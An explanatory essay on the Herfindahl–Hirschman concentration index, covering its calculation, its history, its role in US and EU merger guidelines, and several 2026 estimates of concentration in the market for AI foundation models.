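# The Herfindahl–Hirschman index as a measure of concentration in AI markets

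## How the index is calculated and what it measures

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration, the extent to which a few firms make most of the sales. Economists calculate it by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the squares. A market with a great many tiny firms scores close to zero, and a monopoly scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers and call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to AI models, cloud computing, chips and the minerals they depend on.

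### From shares to a score

For n firms with percentage shares s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market with four firms, whose shares are 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. The squares of these shares are 900, 900, 400 and 400, which add up to an HHI of 2,600. Some economists write the shares as fractions, which gives the same market an HHI of 0.26 on a scale that ends at 1.

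The HHI has no natural unit, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of firms by dividing 10,000 by the HHI. If n firms are all the same size, each has a share of 100/n percent, the squared shares add up to 10,000/n, and the division gives n. The four slightly unequal firms in the Justice Department's example have an HHI of 2,600, so their market is as concentrated as one with about 3.8 equal firms.

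The index rises when there are fewer firms or when their sizes are more uneven. Rosenbluth (1955), in *Measures of Concentration*, shows that on the 0 to 1 scale it equals (1 + c²)/n, where n is the number of firms and c is the standard deviation of their sizes divided by the mean. In the example, the mean share is 25 and every firm is 5 points away from it, so c is 0.2 and the index is 1.04/4, or 0.26, as before. Economics does not require this particular weighting of number and unevenness. *The Anatomy of Concentration* argues that the index gives too much weight to evenness and too little to the number of firms, and that this accounts for the widely cited rise in the concentration of industrial employment. Under a measure that weights the two equally, employment concentration fell from 1990 to 2020.

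The HHI squares market shares so that large firms count for much more than small ones. The older concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest three, four or eight firms, so it misses differences in how those firms divide their combined share. The economics blog Conversable Economist illustrates this with two markets. In the first, one firm has 50 percent, three have 10 percent each and twenty have 1 percent each. In the second, the top four have 20 percent each, with the same twenty small firms behind them. The top four hold 80 percent of both markets, but the HHI is 2,820 in the first and 1,620 in the second, equivalent to 3.5 and 6.2 effective firms. The twenty small firms together hold a fifth of each market but add only 20 points to its HHI.

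The two measures agree less closely in concentrated industries, which are the ones that cause the most concern. Many economists long thought the choice between them hardly mattered in practice, because they rank industries in much the same order. One study of 91 US industries had found a correlation of 0.936 between them. When Hause (1977), in *The Measurement of Concentrated Industrial Structure and the Size Distribution of Firms*, looked only at Swedish industries with an HHI above 1,600, the correlation dropped to 0.614.

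### Hirschman, Herfindahl and the ecologists

Albert Hirschman devised the index to measure how far a country's imports and exports were concentrated among a few trading partners. His 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which dealt with trade as an instrument of power, used the square root of the sum of the partners' squared shares. Orris Herfindahl used the sum without the root in his 1950 dissertation on the US steel industry. Rosenbluth credited the "ingenious" measure to Herfindahl in 1955. In 1961 he said, with some embarrassment, that this was a mistake and probably the reason everyone else had made it.

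Other economists were calling it a Gini index, after the measure of income inequality. This was a worse error, because concentration and inequality are different things. Rosenbluth points out that a monopoly has maximum concentration but no inequality, since there is only one firm. Hirschman claimed priority in a one-page note in 1964, which Conversable Economist reprints in part. He complained that other economists credited his index to Herfindahl, who had only come up with it again later, or to Gini, who had never devised it.

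Ecologists call the same formula Simpson's index and use it to measure the probability that two organisms drawn at random from a habitat belong to the same species. Likewise, the chance that the same firm made two randomly chosen sales in the Justice Department's market is 26 percent. The economists Adajar, Berndt and Conti, whom the blog quotes, think this interpretation partly answers the criticism that the sum of squares is arbitrary. They add that the index's links to market power "remain ambiguous".

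### The link to market power

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost, or to worsen its terms, without losing its customers. The usual measure is the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), divided by price. A firm that charges $100 for a unit with a marginal cost of $85 has a Lerner index of 0.15. In one standard model of competition, the HHI can be derived from the Lerner index in a few lines, and Hause considers this the main theoretical reason to prefer the HHI to other concentration measures.

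The model is Cournot's. Several firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to make, taking the output of the others as fixed, and the price p then depends on the total output Q. Consider a firm that makes q units. One more unit brings in p, but it also pushes the market price down slightly, by an amount −p′(Q), on all q units that the firm was selling anyway. The firm expands until what it gains from the extra unit equals its marginal cost MC:

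p + p′(Q) × q = MC

Rearranging and dividing by p gives the firm's margin:

(p − MC)/p = −p′(Q) × q/p

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. In symbols it is −p/(Q × p′(Q)). Put this into the equation for the margin, write s for the firm's share q/Q, and what remains is

(p − MC)/p = s/ε

Each firm's margin is its market share, s, divided by the elasticity, ε. The average margin in the market, weighted by market share, is therefore the sum of s²/ε across all firms. This equals the HHI, on the 0 to 1 scale, divided by ε.

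Suppose that ε, the elasticity of demand, is 2 in the Justice Department's market. The firms with 30 percent of the market then have margins of 15 percent, and the firms with 20 percent have margins of 10 percent. The average margin, weighted by market share, is 0.26/2, or 13 percent. At a price of $100, the larger firms must have marginal costs of $85 and the smaller ones $90, and in this model the difference in costs is the only reason they are larger. With an elasticity of 1 the average margin is 26 percent, and with an elasticity of 4 it is 6.5 percent, so market power can differ by a factor of four at the same HHI. Calculating a margin from the HHI therefore also requires the elasticity of demand, which market shares don't provide.

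The model also assumes that the firms act independently. If all four colluded perfectly, they could price like a monopolist, whose margin at an elasticity of 2 is 50 percent. For this reason, Hause treats the HHI as a lower bound on reasonable measures of concentration. He also notes that the shares have to reflect some sort of equilibrium. If they swing rapidly and more or less at random, it is hard to see why an economist should care about any index of them.

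The link between the HHI and margins can disappear under a different form of competition. Suppose two firms sell identical products at the same constant cost, each has enough capacity to serve the whole market, and they compete by setting prices. A firm that charges a cent less than its rival takes all the customers, so each has a reason to undercut the other until the price falls to cost. If they split the market equally, the HHI is 5,000. The Cournot formula with an elasticity of 2 would then give a margin of 25 percent, but the actual margin is zero.

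A higher HHI can also accompany a lower price for buyers, even where Cournot's model holds perfectly. Suppose two firms each have a marginal cost of $40, and the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit they sell between them. Each makes 20 units, the price is $60 and the HHI is 5,000. If one firm then cuts its marginal cost to $25, it makes 30 units and its rival makes 15. The HHI rises to 5,556 and the price falls to $55. The average margin rises from 33 to 45 percent, as the formula requires, because costs fell by more than the price did.

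We therefore can't conclude much from an increase in concentration until we know what caused it. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, reviewed the evidence on concentration, markups and mergers and concluded that many of the trends others had read as a decline in competition are likely to be "competition in action". Their position is contested in a long-running debate, and the arithmetic above shows only that it is possible.

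### What to decide before squaring

The calculation assumes that market shares are known. In practice, analysts have to construct them, and their decisions can change the index more than a merger would.

The biggest decision in calculating the index is how to define the relevant market, the set of products and places within which buyers can readily switch. US merger guidelines suggest looking for the smallest market in which a hypothetical monopolist could impose a small but significant and lasting price increase. If buyers would respond by switching to another product, that product belongs in the market too. Official statistics mostly define markets differently. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, point out that the US Census groups goods by how firms make them, so metal soda cans and metal paint cans fall in the same industry, while glass bottles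 and plastic bottles fall in separate ones. But if soda cans became expensive, a soft-drink company could switch to bottles, not to paint cans.

A firm's market share can be measured by revenue, usage or capacity, and the results differ when firms charge different prices. If one firm sells 80 units at $1 and another sells 20 units at $10, the HHI is 6,800 by units and about 5,900 by revenue, and the second firm leads only by revenue. Analysts often use whatever data are available. Akimitsu, for example, uses cloud revenue in place of installed computing capacity and labels it a proxy. Analysts also need to check which company owns each brand. The consumer survey behind the study by Benkard and colleagues listed 22 brands of motor oil in 2006, most of which belonged to three companies.

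The score depends heavily on how one treats the residual, the part of a market that a data source reports only as "others". For example, a source might name three firms with shares of 35, 15 and 10 percent and leave the remaining 40 percent unnamed.

| Treatment of the unnamed 40 percent | HHI |
|---|---|
| Keep it in the total, do not square it | 1,550 |
| Assume firms as large as the smallest named one (four of 10 percent) | 1,950 |
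| Square it as if it were one firm | 3,150 |
| Drop it and rescale the named shares to 100 | 4,306 |

Akimitsu follows the rule in the first row, as do Benkard and colleagues in their main results. This rule treats the residual as countless tiny firms. Any other split would add to the sum, so the result is a lower bound on the true HHI. When the source lists the largest firms in order, there is also an upper bound, because no unnamed firm can be larger than the smallest named one. The residual can add at most its own share times that firm's share, which here is 40 × 10, or 400 points. In this example the two bounds fall on either side of 1,800, so the data are not enough to determine whether the market is highly concentrated.

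The residual and the unit mostly change the level of a score, but the boundary of the market can determine whether the score rises or falls over time. For example, if five towns each have one shop and the shops are of equal size, every town has an HHI of 10,000 and the country has an HHI of 2,000. If a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade in each, the HHI in every town falls to 5,000. Nationally, the chain has 50 percent and the old shops have 10 percent each, so the HHI rises to 3,000 even though shoppers now have two choices instead of one.

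Something like this happened in the United States. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) used records of sales and employment at individual establishments from 1990 to 2014. National concentration rose across the large sectors of the economy. Average concentration within metropolitan areas, counties and ZIP codes fell, and it fell faster in smaller areas. Large chains drove much of both trends. When Walmart opened a store, the HHI in that ZIP code dropped by about 1,500 points, and the market had more competitors than before for at least seven years.

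How product markets are defined can also affect whether measured concentration rises or falls. Benkard and colleagues used an annual survey of about 25,000 US consumers to calculate the HHI for 336 narrow product markets, such as yogurt or car rental for business. The median local HHI fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019, but concentration rose when they pooled the same purchases into 19 broad sectors. For example, when Procter & Gamble introduced Mr. Clean rubber gloves, it took share from the market leader, Playtex. This made the glove market less concentrated but expanded the reach of a company that was already huge in household goods.

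The survey records whether people bought a brand but mostly omits how much they bought, and it leaves out goods that firms sell to other firms. Its results for cars and airlines still closely match industry data. Unlike the other study, Benkard and colleagues find that narrow markets became less concentrated nationally as well as locally. The difference may arise partly because the other study's data record where firms operate, while the survey records what people buy, including imports.

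Akimitsu argues that the AI supply chain largely escapes the boundary problem because each layer is a single step for which users have no substitute. This is easy to accept for a chipmaking machine with only one manufacturer, but harder for AI models, because a buyer might regard a free model run on its own servers as a replacement for a paid one.

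## The index in merger guidelines

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers and can ask a court to block them. They publish guidelines that explain how they choose which mergers to challenge. Under the current edition, from December 2023, the agencies use the HHI to identify mergers they presume unlawful unless the firms show otherwise. Lawyers call this the structural presumption.

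### The current US rule

The agencies define the relevant market and work out each firm's share before the merger. They then add the shares of the merging firms together and recalculate the HHI as if nothing else would change. According to the Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, they presume a merger unlawful if it meets either of these tests:

- The HHI after the merger is above 1,800, and the merger has raised it by more than 100 points.
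- The merged firm's share is above 30 percent, and the merger has raised the HHI by more than 100 points.

The change in the HHI depends only on the two merging firms, because every other firm adds the same amount before and after. Firms with shares a and b add a² + b² to the index while they are separate and (a + b)² once they merge, so the change is

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

In the guidelines' example, a firm with 20 percent of the market merges with a firm with 5 percent. The two firms contribute 425 points to the index before the merger and 625 after it, a rise of 2 × 20 × 5, or 200. That rise meets the second condition of both tests. But the merged firm has only 25 percent of the market, so the presumption applies only if the other firms are large enough to bring the index above 1,800.

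A rise of 100 points is small. Two equal firms exceed it by merging if each has a little over 7 percent of the market, and a firm with 25 percent exceeds it by buying a rival with more than 2 percent. But a firm with half the market can buy a rival with 1 percent without exceeding it, because that raises the HHI by exactly 100.

If all firms in a market are the same size, the presumption covers a merger that reduces their number from seven to six, which leaves an HHI of 1,837, but not one that reduces it from eight to seven. The 30 percent test matters when one large firm faces many small ones. Suppose a firm with 28 percent of the market buys one with 4 percent, and 68 firms with 1 percent each share the rest. The HHI rises by 224 to only 1,092, but the merged firm has 32 percent, so the agencies presume the merger unlawful.

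Both tests require a merger, so a high HHI alone doesn't trigger the presumption. The market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent has an HHI of 2,600, and its four firms can lawfully carry on as they are. If the two smaller firms merged, the HHI would rise by 800 and the presumption would apply. It would not apply if one of the larger firms grew to 60 percent by winning customers from the others, even though the HHI would rise by more than 1,500.

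### The presumption in court

The presumption comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The Court held that if a merger gives a firm an "undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increases concentration, it is so likely to lessen competition that judges must block it unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Court declined to name the smallest share that would be undue, but said that 30 percent was clearly enough.

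The justices did not use the HHI or define a significant increase numerically. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) puts the rise in the HHI in that case at roughly 600 points, six times the present threshold. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the 100-point threshold has a firm basis in precedent. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could accept the presumption and still reject the agencies' numbers.

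Once an agency has established the presumption, the firms have to rebut it, for example by showing that new competitors would soon enter or that the merger would cut costs enough to keep prices down. The further the figures are above the thresholds, the stronger this evidence has to be. *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (Nocke and Whinston, 2022) quotes two former antitrust officials, Carl Shapiro and Howard Shelanski, who found that the government wins almost every case in which it establishes the presumption.

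Most mergers never get to court, and agencies have applied the thresholds to these more loosely. Nocke and Whinston examined FTC figures on 1,359 in-depth investigations from 1996 to 2011. Only 29 involved a rise in the HHI of less than 100 points, which suggests the agency rarely looked closely at such mergers. Many mergers far above the thresholds went through without conditions.

### From 1968 to 2023

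The Justice Department's first guidelines, from 1968, relied mostly on the shares of the merging firms. The department would oppose a merger of two firms with 4 percent each if the top four firms had more than 75 percent of the market, or two firms with 5 percent each in less concentrated markets.

The 1982 guidelines introduced the HHI and were much more lenient than the earlier ones. A merger of two firms with 5 percent each raised the index by 50 points, which in most markets was too little to bring a challenge. The economists Dennis Carlton and Sam Peltzman trace the choice of index to William Baxter, who then ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. He admired a 1964 paper by George Stigler that linked the HHI to the likelihood of successful collusion.

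| Guidelines | Highly concentrated market | Rise that triggered the presumption there | Mergers the agencies would normally allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | HHI below 1,000, or a rise below 100 (below 50 if the HHI was above 1,800) |
| 2010 | Above 2,500 | More than 200 | HHI below 1,500, or a rise below 100 |
| 2023 | Above 1,800 | More than 100 | None specified |

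Under the 1982 guidelines, the Justice Department would probably have challenged a merger that raised the HHI by 150 points to 2,400. The 2010 guidelines put such a merger in a middle category that called for a closer look, and since 2023 the agencies have again presumed it unlawful. The 30 percent test was new in 2023, although the 1982 guidelines had a similar provision for leading firms with at least 35 percent of the market. The agencies dropped that provision in 1992.

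The agencies raised the thresholds in 2010 to bring them closer to their actual practice. When they restored the old thresholds in 2023, they wrote that these "better reflect both the law and the risks of competitive harm". They referred to experience and evidence gathered since 2010, but the endnote with this explanation cites only earlier guidelines and court decisions. One can therefore fairly object that they gave no new economic evidence for the change, though the same objection applies to every earlier edition. Nocke and Whinston point out that the agencies never clearly explained the economic basis for the 1968 or 1982 thresholds, and that the reason they gave in 2010 wasn't economic either.

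The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group critical of the 2023 draft, objected that an agency with limited staff may not be able to challenge more mergers even if lower thresholds seem to allow it. The agencies did not challenge every merger above the higher 2010 thresholds.

The thresholds stayed in effect after the change of administration in 2025. The FTC's new chairman, Ferguson (2025), confirmed in *Merger Guidelines*, a February 18 memo to his staff, that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect at both agencies. He called them largely a restatement of earlier guidelines and case law, and noted that presidents of both parties had kept guidelines they inherited. He argued that if each new administration rescinded the last one's guidelines, businesses couldn't plan around them and courts wouldn't rely on them. This is a good reason to keep an existing threshold, but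 not a reason to prefer 1,800 to 2,500.

As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have revised the guidelines since. In mid-2026, the Justice Department introduced a narrower form of its in-depth information request and a model timetable for reviews, as Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* reports. These changes affect the speed and burden of a review, not the HHI thresholds.

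### Does the level matter, or only the change?

A merger can raise prices in two ways. The merged firm may find it profitable to charge more on its own, because some customers who leave one of its products will now switch to another that it sells. Economists call this a unilateral effect. A merger can also leave so few firms that they can coordinate prices more easily.

Nocke and Whinston studied unilateral effects and asked how much a merger would have to cut the firms' costs to leave consumers no worse off. The larger the required saving, the more dangerous the merger. They found that the required saving depends heavily on the change in the HHI and hardly at all on its level, although the agencies' main test uses both.

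The reason is easiest to see in Cournot's model, where each firm's margin equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, ε. Suppose two firms with the same share s merge and the price stays where it was. Each firm's margin was s/ε before the merger. The merged firm has twice the share, so it will want a margin of 2s/ε, and it can only have this at the old price if its cost falls. As a fraction of the old cost, the fall has to be

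s/(ε − s)

The change in the HHI, on the 0 to 1 scale, is 2s², so we can work out s from the change. We can then work out the required saving from s and the elasticity. The calculation doesn't use the other firms' shares.

For example, let two firms with 10 percent each merge in a market where ε is 2 and the price is $100. Each has a margin of 5 percent and a marginal cost of $95. The merged firm will set a margin of 10 percent, so for the price to stay at $100, its marginal cost has to fall to $90, a saving of 5.3 percent. If a single firm holds the other 80 percent of the market, the HHI after the merger is 6,800, and the agencies presume the merger unlawful. If 80 firms with 1 percent each hold that share instead, the HHI is 480 and there is no presumption. In the model, the merger needs the same saving in both markets.

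If the merging firms differ in size, the saving also depends on how their combined share is split between them, but still not on their rivals' shares. Nocke and Whinston also found that rivals' shares do not affect the saving in two standard models where firms sell differentiated products and compete on price.

The right threshold depends heavily on the elasticity of demand, ε, and on how much the merger cuts costs. In Cournot's model, a merger of equals that cuts costs by 5 percent harms consumers if it raises the HHI by more than 102 points when ε is 1.5, or by more than 283 points when ε is 2.5. If the merger cuts costs by 3 percent and ε is 1.5, the limit is 38 points.

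#### The beer mergers

Nocke and Whinston then tested the idea on American beer, using a more realistic model of demand that other economists had estimated from sales data. They simulated every possible merger between two of five brewers in each of 39 local markets, 390 mergers in all. For each merger, they calculated the cost saving needed to leave consumers no worse off, and compared it with the HHI after the merger and with the change in the HHI.

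In one version of the model, an extra 100 points of change in the index raised the required saving by 3.15 percentage points. An extra 1,000 points in the level of the index raised it by only 0.35 percentage points, which was not statistically different from zero. In the other version, a higher level very slightly reduced the required saving. More flexible statistical models found some effect of the level, but it was often small, and it rose in some ranges and fell in others. A higher level made harm much more likely only in very concentrated markets.

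The paper also compared possible rules. If mergers cut costs by 3 percent, the best rule based only on the change in the HHI blocks mergers that raise it by more than 113 or 163 points, depending on the version. That rule did almost as well for consumers as judging each merger perfectly. The 1982 and 2010 thresholds did much worse, and left consumers worse off on balance unless savings reached about 5 percent.

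With savings of 3 percent, at least 98 percent of the simulated mergers that the 2010 guidelines presumed harmful did harm consumers. Most of the errors were among mergers that the guidelines treated as safe. About two-thirds of the mergers where the HHI stayed below 1,500 were harmful.

On this evidence, the agencies were right to lower the thresholds in 2023, and the 100-point threshold for the increase in the index is close to where it should be. The 1,800-point threshold for the index's level is harder to defend because, unless the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market, it exempts mergers in less concentrated markets that can do just as much harm.

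These are simulated mergers in one industry, though, and firms might propose a different mix. The simulations also leave out new entrants and rivals that change their products in response, both of which could hold prices down. Much also depends on how far mergers usually cut costs, and economists know little about this. A study of US manufacturing plants found no productivity gain from mergers on average. Another found a gain of about 6 percent at acquired concrete plants, but prices still rose. Nocke and Whinston consider 5 percent optimistic for a typical merger.

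The best remaining argument for using the level of the HHI is the risk of coordination between firms, which was probably part of Baxter's reason for adopting the index. In some models, firms can sustain collusion only if there are few enough of them. Nocke and Whinston accept this possibility, but they know of no general result that links the level of the HHI to the savings a merger would need to offset that risk. They add that merger investigations in recent years have mostly concerned unilateral effects. Shapiro argued in 2010 that, when products differ, a market's HHI is a poor guide to how far a merged firm will raise prices on its own.

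### Why not just compare prices?

Miller, Berry and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI in merger review* why the thresholds can't be tested by checking whether prices are higher in markets where the HHI is higher. Price and concentration both result from demand, costs and whatever else shapes a market, so a correlation between them doesn't show what a merger would do.

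A remote town, for example, may have only two gas stations and high prices because few people live there and fuel is expensive to deliver. We can learn little from that about a merger of two stations in a city. The bias can also go the other way. When a firm cuts its costs and takes customers from its rival, as in the earlier two-firm example, the HHI rises while the price falls. With enough such markets in the data, a regression would make concentration appear to lower prices.

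Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton, who helped write the article, had already made a broader version of this criticism in *Do Increasing Markups Matter* (2019). They called the older "structure-conduct-performance" approach discredited. That approach tried to explain how industries perform by how concentrated they are. They argued that industries differ so much that economists also need careful studies of each one.

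None of this refutes the structural presumption. Miller and colleagues write that economic theory is consistent with presuming harm when a merger makes a concentrated market more concentrated. Their criticism also does not apply to Nocke and Whinston, who simulated each merger's effect from a model of demand and costs rather than inferring it from price differences between markets.

### The case for a simple rule

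Defenders of the presumption can justify it on practical grounds even if the HHI doesn't measure harm accurately. A full analysis requires data on margins, costs and where customers would go if prices rose, which an agency often lacks when deciding whether to investigate. Market shares are easier to obtain. The agencies call the presumption "highly administrable", and firms can use it to estimate, before signing a deal, whether the agencies are likely to object.

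This is a strong argument for a simple rule, but a rule based only on the change in the index would be simpler. Calculating the change requires only the two merging firms' shares, while calculating the level requires every firm's share, including those of any firms that a data source groups together as a residual. The agencies would still have to define the market, which is often the most contested step.

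### The European Union's safe harbors

The European Commission uses the HHI mainly to identify mergers that are unlikely to be a problem. A merger outside these safe harbors gets a closer look, but the Commission does not presume it unlawful. In its draft guidelines of April 30, 2026, as Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* summarizes them, a merger had to meet one of four conditions:

- The merging firms have a combined share below 25 percent.
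- They have a combined share below 50 percent, and the HHI rises by less than 150.
- The HHI after the merger is below 1,000.
- The HHI after the merger is between 1,000 and 2,000, and it has risen by less than 250.

The first condition is new as a separate safe harbor. Neither it nor the second condition depends on the level of the HHI, which fits the research better than a fixed ceiling would. The Commission also proposed to use the same thresholds for mergers between competitors and for other mergers, such as those between a supplier and its customer. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* notes that these other mergers would lose a separate safe harbor for shares up to 30 percent. All the thresholds were indicative, and the Commission could still find harm below them, particularly in markets where innovation matters.

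Some mergers that the US agencies presume unlawful would fall within a safe harbor under the Commission's draft. If a firm with 45 percent of the market buys one with 1.5 percent, the HHI rises by 135 points and the merged firm has 46.5 percent. This merger triggers the US presumption but meets the Commission's second condition. The merger of firms with 20 and 5 percent would also be presumed unlawful in the US but fall within the draft's safe harbor if it left the HHI at 1,900.

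The Commission adopted the new guidelines on December 7, 2026, and will apply them to mergers notified from January 1, 2027. The thresholds above are those of the April draft, and the final ones may differ. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) presents the reform as a relaxation that France and Germany had pushed for. Even under the old guidelines, the Commission approved more than 99 percent of the cases it reviewed over the past ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

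The new guidelines are stricter in one respect, because they cover "killer acquisitions" for the first time. In these deals, a company buys a rival to shut down a product that is still in development. HHI thresholds can't be used to detect them, because a firm that hasn't sold anything has a market share of zero, so buying it leaves the index unchanged.

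## Foundation models: one market, several scores

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. HHI scores published for this market in 2026 range from about 360 to 5,539. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest, based on counts of business relationships between companies. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates shares of inference, the business of running trained models for customers. The other three scores are from Akimitsu.

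| What the score counts | HHI | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented business relationships, November 2022 to October 2026 | about 360 | 28 | Cen and colleagues |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
| Usage on the routing service OpenRouter, July 20, 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Estimated shares of inference, first quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Du |
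| Frontier models released in early 2026, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 | Akimitsu |

### How the researchers got these numbers

Cen and colleagues searched Google for articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 model developers, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. They calculated each company's share as its fraction of all recorded relationships. For relationships that concern AI models, the HHI is 0.036 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 360. But the 1,204 companies in this group include customers as well as developers, and a contract worth billions counts as much as a pilot project. The researchers expect that an HHI based on revenue shares would be higher.

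Comparing this score to 1,800 is also a problem because each relationship counts for both companies in it. A company that took part in every relationship on record would have a share of only 50 percent, and if it had many partners, the HHI would be little more than 2,500. Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration in their whole network is rising, because the best-connected tenth of companies hold a growing share of the relationships. But they report that the effective number of companies has risen too, which means the HHI has fallen. Both changes happen when many small companies join a network.

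Akimitsu calculated the score of 490 by counting the frontier models, those near the leading edge, in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. A developer that releases ten models gets ten times the share of a developer that releases one, even if nobody uses the ten. The score is therefore some indication of how many organizations can build such models, but very little indication of who sells them.

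Grouping the same releases by country gives 5,539 for 2026, but from only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives exactly this score, and moving one model from the leading country to the second would lower it to 5,198. The last full year, 2025, is a better guide. Chinese organizations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which puts the HHI between about 4,040 and 4,150, depending on which countries released the other 17. Neither year's score measures market concentration in the sense used in merger review, because developers in the same country compete with each other. Both are closer to Hirschman's original use of the index, which was to measure how far a country depends on a few others.

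The OpenRouter score is the only one of Akimitsu's three that measures what people use. OpenRouter gives software developers a single interface to hundreds of models (*Demand for LLMs*, 2025) and publishes how many tokens, or chunks of text, each model processes. On July 20, 2026, the largest provider had a 19 percent share, and no other reached 16 percent. The figures leave out everyone who uses a chatbot or buys directly from a model developer. They probably make the market look less concentrated than it is, because a company that has settled on one model developer has little reason to use a service built for switching. *Demand for LLMs* also found that a few apps dominate the platform, so one popular app can move the shares by changing its default model.

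Du's score is the closest to the measure a merger review would use, but it is also the hardest to check. The paper uses OpenRouter's price list for 318 models, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 price milestones, none of which show how much anyone bought. Du acknowledges that the market shares are based on a proxy for sales but does not name it.

The series falls from 4,558 in early 2023 to 3,215 a year later, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. Du calls the last two values "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 guidelines, but both are highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines. Du infers from the fall that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. That inference looks weaker under the current threshold.

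OpenAI's loss of its near-monopoly accounts for more than the whole fall in the index. Du reports that its share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, which cut its contribution from 4,225 points to 1,156. Several rivals grew substantially over the same period, and the combined contribution of all other developers rose from about 330 points to 930, partly because the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 percent in 18 months.

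### A rough score from revenue

Revenue would be a better basis than tokens, since developers charge very different prices. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, earned more revenue than any competitor in July 2026 despite charging higher prices. According to Akimitsu, Chinese models handled about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter that month.

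Enough revenue figures are now public to calculate a lower bound for the score. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports, and Anthropic's was about $17 billion. ByteDance, xAI, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot may together add $2 billion, based on rough annual figures and targets in 凤凰网's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

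The large unknown is what Google earns from Gemini. If it earned nothing, Anthropic and OpenAI would have 59 and 34 percent, and the HHI would be about 4,600. As Google's revenue grows, it first lowers the score by shrinking the other two shares, and then raises it again as its own share gets large. The low point comes when Google earns about $13 billion:

(17² + 10² + 13.4²) / (17 + 10 + 13.4 + 2)² ≈ 0.316

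That is an HHI of about 3,160, so no figure for Google would bring the market close to 1,800. To get the score below that threshold, other small developers would have to sell much more than they appear to. Together with the five above, they would need about $15 billion in sales a quarter, spread thinly across many firms.

The two main figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year came through cloud marketplaces. Excluding all of it would be a large overcorrection, but would lower the floor only to about 2,900.

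A larger doubt is whether this is one market. Consumers bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, and a person who pays for ChatGPT chooses among different products from a bank that builds software on Claude. But splitting the market would more likely raise the scores than lower them. For commercial sales of models as a whole, I therefore put far more weight on a score above 3,000 than on 1,149.

### Contested or concentrating?

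A market can score high on the index even when its leaders change often. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them. Entrants with open-source models, which others can run themselves, drove much of the growth in supply. These models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, so a developer that falls behind the best models soon competes with much cheaper ones.

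Open-source models had less than 30 percent of tokens at that time, so most buyers were still paying the premium. Akimitsu's figure of 66 percent for Chinese open-weight models in July 2026 suggests a very fast shift since then, at least among OpenRouter's users. Leaders who can lose that much usage within months are not well protected on OpenRouter.

The argument that the market will concentrate is based on costs. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), which Akimitsu calls the most rigorous economics on the question, that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent push the market toward a few firms. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it serves, and the same model can write code, translate and answer medical questions. The biggest seller can spread its training costs over the most customers and afford the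 next, larger model. Anthropic alone has committed to spend at least $231 billion on computing from Google and Amazon over the coming decade.

The main evidence against this comes from followers that train models cheaply. Du lists a training cost of $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3, and attributes the gap to a more efficient design rather than cheaper inputs. This shows that a follower can get close to the frontier for little money, but not that a small firm can afford to lead.

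Demirer and colleagues also found that no single model dominates across uses, and that most firms concentrate their usage on one model. Narrower markets could therefore have stronger leaders. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) adapts their HHI calculation for different uses on OpenRouter and finds a few commercial providers dominant in programming, translation, law and health. If a price rise would not make programmers switch to a model that codes badly, a single score for all uses understates the concentration they face.

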